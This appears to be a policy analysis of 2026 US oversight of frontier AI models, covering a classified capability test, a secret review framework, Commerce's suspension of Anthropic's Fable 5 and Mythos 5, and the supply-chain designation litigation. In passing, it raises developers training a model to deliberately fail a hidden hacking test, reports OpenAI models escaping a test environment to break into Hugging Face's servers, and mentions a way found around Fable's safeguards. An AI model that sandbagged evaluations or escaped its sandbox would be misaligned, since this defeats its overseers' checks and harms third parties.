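The argument for keeping the test secret is that developers could otherwise prepare for it. Unlike on most benchmarks, a company might want a low score, and if it knew the tasks, it could train a model to fail them while keeping most of its skill at hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts confidential tests as a way to prevent gaming and contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data. But he thinks that hiding the results and the overall structure of the tests is much more dangerous than hiding the questions. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, allows that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark,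 as Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*. However, he sees no good reason to hide how the programme works.

The framework could also gradually reveal the secret threshold to developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, so it could submit one version, learn that it falls short, train the model further and ask again. After a few rounds, the developer would know roughly where the threshold was. McBarnet and Whelan expected companies to use official guidance on open standards similarly. The agencies could limit the number of requests, but companies outside the framework would get no answers. The largest laboratories, which build the models the threshold is meant to cover, would then know the most about where it lies.

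Kit Conklin supports the order's whole design in deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of reactions from the Atlantic Council, another think tank. Conklin argues that voluntary review, classified benchmarks and strong protection for companies' intellectual property will let the government understand the risks without slowing American developers in their competition with China, and considers this far better than a broad licensing requirement. This defence depends on developers cooperating.

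### Why a developer would take part

The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats this as the order's main flaw, because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a laboratory that is reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary, or changes its mind. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council can easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process.

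Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, expects American laboratories to take part, if only to head off more invasive regulation. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law specialist, points out that companies will need to participate if they want federal business. The Center for American Progress sees something closer to coercion, describing the June export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. It thinks OpenAI had those controls in mind when it agreed two weeks later to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

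*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a very different reading, in which the administration felt it had to take some action, "no matter how timid". The two accounts can be reconciled because the order itself requires little of developers, and the pressure on them comes from powers the government holds under other laws.

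This weakens the argument that official vagueness closes loopholes. A designation has practical force only if the developer fears losing a contract or receiving an export-control letter. The order's limits, including the 30 days, do not apply to the government's contracting and export-control powers. Those powers also work unevenly, because a large American company with government customers has a great deal to lose, while a foreign developer may have almost nothing.

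Smaller American companies may stay out simply because they do not know enough about the framework. Semafor reports industry concerns that companies the White House has not briefed may decline a review for this reason.

### Which models it covers

Officials can also read a vague text narrowly. Sacks, who had reportedly lobbied against the order, argued after the signing that officials intended it only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Mythos would count, but an ordinary update such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would not. Mowshowitz does not find this limit in the order. He adds that Opus 4.8 was substantially better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, though nowhere near as good as Mythos.

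Section 3(a) refers to a threshold, which suggests a fixed level of capability rather than an improvement over an earlier model. But the framework the administration completed in August reportedly uses another test. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on White House meetings, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

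Whether a model meets the standard can depend on whether the test is a fixed level, a step change or the state of the art. Suppose the NSA scores models out of 100 on a set of hacking tasks. Company A's first model scored 45 and company B's scored 48. The table shows the results for their next four releases under one version of each test.

| Next releases, in order | Score | Fixed level: at least 60 | Step change: at least 15 points above the company's last model | State of the art: highest score so far |
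|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's second model | 62 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A's third model | 70 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| B's second model | 66 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A's fourth model | 77 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

Under the step-change test, A's most capable model escapes review because A reached 77 in small steps. A company could do this deliberately by releasing updates more often, which would be creative compliance with a standard rather than a numerical threshold. The state-of-the-art test exempts B's second model, although that model is better at hacking than the one A had to submit at the start. If a score of 62 was dangerous enough to justify a review, it is not obvious why 66 should be safe merely because a competitor has reached 70. One possible answer is that defenders have had time to prepare, but that depends on how quickly they fix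 their software. Ferren notes that consistent patching remains unsolved, especially for organisations such as school districts and water treatment plants.

The exclusion of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, is a plainer example of narrowing. The order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones. Ferren notes that researchers have already used open models to reproduce Mythos-style reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so reviewing one beforehand would arguably be more useful than reviewing a closed one. According to Mitchell, officials told industry representatives in August that they were considering adding open models later.

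On the other hand, "national security risks" is a broader phrase than "advanced cyber capabilities". If the reports are accurate, the framework might cover the pathogen-designing model that section 3(a) seems to miss. Officials had apparently narrowed the category in one respect and widened it in another within two months, without changing the text of the order.

### A classified number

The arguments for and against an open standard depend on officials exercising judgement, which they may not do. Just Security argues that cyber capability suits a precise threshold unusually well, because whether a software vulnerability exists and whether a model exploits it are both yes-or-no questions. If the NSA has chosen such a threshold, it is applying a bright-line rule that most of the public cannot see.

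Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their overall scale, suspected that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a threshold of 10^26 operations. Few people can check this guess. It does not fit well with the order's call for an assessment of cyber capabilities, although the agencies could use compute to decide which models to test.

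If Ball were right, the government's standard would have the weaknesses of California's threshold without its main strength, which is that it lets developers plan. Secrecy might stop a developer from aiming just below 10^26, but the standard would still miss the Claude models that Anthropic trained below that figure for ordinary reasons. Ball points out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers could be training a model without knowing whether the order applied to it. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

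Developers whose models do face review have a separate problem, because they do not know what would satisfy the reviewers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in late June that nobody knew the requirements for release. Even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Publishing the threshold for coverage would not resolve that complaint, because officials would still have no settled requirements for models above it.

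### Whether this order is better than none

Ball called the signed order a "small-medium sized" mistake. In May, when the order looked abandoned, he and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had both thought its scheme was probably worse than nothing. It was unclear to Ball what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer, and he thought the government was building the machinery for a licensing regime.

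Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, was glad the order existed and worried less than Ball about licensing. But he agreed with Ball about the secrecy and objected to the NSA's role. He would have preferred the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that already tested models for the government, because it is more transparent and its independence from the intelligence agencies would guard against the programme gradually expanding. He also warned that Europeans might trust American models less, and buy fewer of them, if a spy agency had to pass them first. DeBlanc-Knowles said that splitting the work between agencies may also leave companies unsure whom to approach about what.

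Chilson focused on the missing deadlines. Without them, officials could delay a model by not deciding whether it qualified or by not agreeing on its partners. He thought they could use these gaps to favor some companies over others, or to give short-term security concerns too much weight.

The choice of trusted partners worries people with different politics. In Crews and Melugin's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation, credits the administration with rejecting licensing but is wary of the government's growing role in identifying frontier models and selecting partners. Vigliarolo (2026), in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, reports similar unease among policy experts. Nothing in the order's text would rule out a hypothetical case from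 the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

Even so, several critics preferred the order to having none. Chilson thought it might improve on the informal approach that preceded it, which was already open to arbitrary use. Mowshowitz raised about ten objections, including the leverage it gives a president over developers, but concluded that it was better than nothing. He wanted Congress to turn it into law as soon as possible.

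Their argument depends on what officials were doing before June. According to Mowshowitz, the government had already vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to give more organisations access to Mythos, without a published procedure. Officials therefore had discretion before the order and would have kept it if Trump had not signed. The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?* reports that the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon welcomed that "a structure and a process" now existed on paper.

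Written limits can be useful even when nobody can enforce them in court. Members of Congress and journalists can point to the 30-day limit if a review lasts 60 days. But they can do this only for the parts of the process they can read, and the order left most details to a framework that the agencies had yet to write.

### The framework and the records suit

The administration announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to see the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

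The next day officials presented the document to invited companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even those companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September. Some participants felt they had received little guidance. Others told Mitchell that this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology. Officials and their defenders have given that reason and national security for not publishing the document.

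People briefed on the framework have described some of its contents. During the government's review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Various officials, rather than a single office, would conduct the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This would make the 30 days more useful for testing but leave developers less time to fix any problems. The framework contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although in July OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

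Withholding the document gives an advantage to the companies that have seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from both left and right wants the framework published. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and argued that it cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

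On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued four federal bodies for failing to produce it. The suit does not depend on the executive order, so section 5(c) does not block it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for giving them access, and expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The case therefore concerns whether the government can keep the whole programme secret rather than just the test.

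The parties agreed in September on what the government would look for, but the agreement produced no documents for the public. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, replied that it was withholding everything it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the material, which runs to 60 pages. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.

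The government cited three exemptions for the framework. One covers national security information, but under the Act it applies only to material officials have properly classified. Citing it is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, unless officials have since classified the document or regard part of it as classified. Another exemption covers internal deliberations and presidential communications. Hammond, who filed his own request for the framework, had argued in August that the agencies have no executive privilege and that a final decision of this kind is a public record. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions when it reported on 6 November.

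Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the framework's legal basis. The government identified only a draft of an executive order dated 24 May, which it is withholding too.

The other 28 records are messages to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says these names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. If so, whether a company becomes a trusted partner may depend partly on whether it was already the developer's customer. The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the procedure for choosing them.

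## How officials used their discretion in 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to stop a release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department stopped two models anyway, using a power it normally applies to sales of chips and chip-making machines.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first public version of a Mythos-class model, with safeguards meant to contain its hacking abilities. Anthropic's system passed certain questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was not open to the public.

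At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that Lutnick threatened criminal penalties. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), it switched both models off for everyone.

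Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the problem was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do the same things. It added that applying a standard this strict to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

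*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts this and describes the alarm among allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what that meant.

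The model with fewer limits on hacking returned first, to selected organisations, while Fable, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable to the public. That order makes sense if officials worried mainly about how many people had access. On 30 June the department withdrew the directive altogether, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records, and access returned on 1 July.

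### How an is-informed letter works

Most American export controls are public. An exporter looks up its product, the destination and the buyer in the Export Administration Regulations, and applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if the rules require a licence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an is-informed letter, without changing the published rules.

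Suppose an American firm sells a measuring machine, which needs no licence, to a factory in China. BIS suspects that the factory works for Chinese military intelligence, so it tells the firm in a confidential letter that this sale now requires a licence. After receiving the letter, the firm breaks the law if it ships the machine without a licence. The firm can apply for one, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but BIS can send the letter without their agreement. A competitor that hasn't received a letter can keep selling the same machine until BIS writes to it too or publishes a general rule.

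Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, including one to Nvidia about its H20 chip, often before introducing a public restriction. The letter to Anthropic named only one company and two products, but it restricted foreigners everywhere, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

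Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)** allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

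The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose, which meant that even a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices needed one.

Commerce might answer that a hostile agency can hide behind an account in a friendly country. That would explain a broad restriction on customers, but it poorly explains restricting employees whom Anthropic had already identified and hired. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. By 18 June, members of the House were questioning the department about the action, according to a letter from Rep. Liccardo's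 office (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

When a person uses Fable, their request travels to a data centre and they receive text in return. The model's weights (its parameters) stay on the server. Copying the weights to a computer in France would very probably be an export. It is unclear whether letting a person in France send questions to the model is also an export.

The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. But this requires a "release" of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes BIS, which said when explaining a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

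BIS has taken a similar view of cloud software. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its controls if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. The bill is some evidence of that, but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt. In November, BIS acted against Chinese companies' remote use of chips by requiring licences for the chips going into the data centres.

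The best argument for treating access to a model as an export is that customers can distill it, since each answer they collect may transfer a little of what makes the model valuable. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way. Commerce could argue that allowing unrestricted access amounts to transferring the technology gradually.

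The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code a programmer wrote. This is slow and difficult, and the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not turn object code into a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a chat with Fable into a release of Fable. Customers can also distil any capable model, so that possibility gives no reason to control only two of them.

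Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a theory that avoids this problem. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, the answer may itself be controlled technology, and the company has plainly released it to the user. This seems a firmer basis for controlling particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop.

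Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely available. The essay describes this defence as plausible, though it would have been a strange one for a model that had been public for three days. Judging by the published arguments, Commerce's legal position was weak, particularly on restricting people inside the United States, but no court has confirmed this.

### A lawsuit, a hearing and very little paper

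Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable, brought the challenge in Washington on 23 June. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* quotes the American start-up's complaint that every day without the model disrupted its operations. Legion, which has employees in Canada, claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

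Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, eighteen days after it took effect, and Legion dropped the case before a judge reached the merits. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open, and Commerce could send another developer the same letter and do a great deal of damage before a court ruled on it.

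Her description is close to what Anthropic reported, except that officials did offer some evidence orally. Anthropic had no notice before the letter arrived on a Friday evening. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the public learned the letter's legal basis only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Yet Anthropic says it had spent weeks before Fable's launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

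In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. He would not say whether Jassy had called, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jayapal thought the episode looked like ad hoc enforcement. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply to everyone.

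Representative Ami Bera also asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's process. The order has no penalty for staying out, but Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, was in effect telling Congress that those controls could serve as one.

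### OpenAI's unpublished list

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos. It had shown the government what the model could do, and at the government's request it limited access to a small group of organisations. OpenAI described them as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls them "government-approved", which is a stronger claim, since a company can share names without seeking approval.

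The records that the White House is withholding from Protect Democracy suggest that officials approved the partners, since the earliest message naming cleared partners is dated the day before OpenAI's launch. Neither OpenAI nor the government published the list. A hospital or software company missing from the list could not tell whether OpenAI had left it out or officials had turned it down.

OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the administration barred the public release of OpenAI's model and lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. The accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse, though refusing would have been hard two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

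A request from officials gives those affected less to challenge than a letter containing a legal directive. Legion could quote the directive and dispute the statutes it rested on, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had to sue over a product that OpenAI had agreed not to sell to them yet.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used its discretion against Anthropic earlier in the year, in a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

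On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation in a social media post. He also forbade companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

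The paperwork came afterwards. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each under a different statute, and had to challenge them in different courts.

10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain that finding to Congress. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the designation under this statute in March and struck it down on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

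Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She found that the department had offered only boilerplate on less intrusive measures. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary, but the one in the file came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael dated the four-page assessment the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

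Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company due process. The government had already conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction, but left the department free to choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

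41 U.S.C. 4713 has a broader definition. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and it covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic lost under this statute on 25 September, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement about Claude's use in a military operation had also left the department unsure whether it would work as needed. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. On due process, the statute lets officials give notice after acting in urgent cases. Anthropic (2026) states in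 its brief that it received the written determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after the exclusion took effect.

The courts differed about facts as well as law. Lin found that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software. She traced one well-known set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Katsas gave more weight to the fact that Anthropic trains its values into Claude. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large model is a black box, so this cannot by itself explain excluding one company's.

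Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had made clear which threats it meant. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

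On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, one designation is void and the other stands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

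### Did discretion close a loophole?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Supply-chain designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Is-informed letter | Request to OpenAI | Two designations under different statutes |
| Warning | None | Talks before the launch | A three-day ultimatum |
| Reasons | No details in the letter | None published | A four-page memo, disclosed after Anthropic sued |
| Duration | 18 days | Until about the end of June | One struck down after almost six months, one still in force |
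| Court rulings | None | None | One for Anthropic, one against |

Commerce acted just three days after Fable's release. It had taken about a year to control Nvidia's A800 and, after the next rule, a year and a half to control the H20. If a model can help strangers break into hospitals or power stations, a year is far too long. Commerce saved time partly by skipping discussions with other departments, which might have narrowed the order.

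A fixed threshold might have missed both Mythos 5 and Fable. Anthropic trained some Claude models below California's threshold, and these two may have been among them. The statute would not have stopped their release even if they had exceeded the threshold. A fixed score on hacking tests would probably have caught Mythos 5. It might also have caught Fable, depending on whether the testers left the safeguards on and which ways around them they already knew. A threshold set before release cannot account for a weakness that someone finds afterwards, so the case for discretion is strong on this point.

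Commerce's decision is harder to defend if, as Anthropic claimed, other public models could do the same things. In that case, Commerce removed one source of a capability and left the others on sale. A uniform test would have covered both Anthropic's model and GPT-5.5, or neither. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and officials may have known something Anthropic did not, but they have published nothing that would let anyone check.

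Unlike Nvidia, Anthropic had not used a loophole, because no federal rule governed the release. The officials stretched a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries by applying it to every foreigner in the world. They did narrow the gap in the executive order, because after Kessler's testimony American laboratories know they may get a letter if they skip the voluntary review.

That threat has limits, since a letter could not recall an open model or do much to a foreign laboratory. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry more that if a developer finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model and no law requires it to tell the government, its executives may now hesitate to do so. Officials can use this kind of discretion only on what they hear about, and a company that has watched a rival lose its best product over a weekend has reason to tell them less.

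It is hard to judge whether officials treated like cases alike. OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6 before releasing it, while Fable was already in public use, and that difference could justify treating OpenAI more gently. But Just Security found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the company's fight with the Defense Department was a factor. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing review may depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the President's directive and the Defense Department's actions, so it does not establish Commerce's motives. Commerce could have dispelled the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

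The administration's other policies make it harder to find a consistent principle behind the letter. Dean Ball called the letter "baffling" because the same government had been loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. A week before the letter, Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Commerce then made Anthropic disable AI that allied governments depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a nation dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

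Most of those harmed by the June shutdown had no part in the dispute. Anthropic estimated that Fable reached hundreds of millions of people, and businesses such as Legion lost a tool they had built on. The designation threatened Anthropic more directly. Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that reinstating the government's measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. The June shutdown had no such justification for its breadth, and it harmed more than one company.

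Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has worked out which technical features of a model concern it, the bureau could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that its lists do not yet cover. Every developer would then know what requires a licence, but would also have a published limit to design around, as Nvidia did.

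## Vague safety commitments written by AI companies

The Commerce Department controlled access to Fable 5 for eighteen days. For most other models in 2026, the developer decided when to release them and with what safeguards, following a frontier safety framework it had written itself. Companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish these frameworks, which should let outsiders predict what a developer will do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

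### How a framework binds the company that wrote it

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its safety framework names that capability and describes a threshold, perhaps "significant" help to someone with a "basic" technical background. Staff test the model, and if it has crossed the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights. The company must hold the model back until those safeguards are ready.

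The company has to interpret its commitment at every step. Its staff choose the tests and how hard to push the model during them. If the model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, the company has to decide whether that amounts to significant help. It also has to decide whether a filter that stops most attempts to misuse the model is good enough, and whether giving the model to a few hundred customers counts as deploying it.

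In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models when it released them. It let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, but took about three weeks to publish a document on the model's safety. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". Google kept its promise if an experimental release doesn't count as a release, and nobody outside Google had the authority to decide whether it does.

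### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models that existed then, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic described both in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models. It committed to pause training or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

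Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

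Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had missed a three-month deadline for one round of tests by three days. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to give warning well before a model reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It extended the testing interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

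All of these lapses concerned fairly precise terms. Because the policy specified three months, Anthropic could report that it was three days late. Anyone, including Anthropic, would have found it much harder to show that the company had let risks rise above an "acceptable" level.

A precise commitment also lets anyone who compares its versions see what changed. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote specifying which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. The amendment widened the exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, so the standard it met was slightly narrower than the one it had published in March.

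### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic replaced most of this structure with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It explained that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

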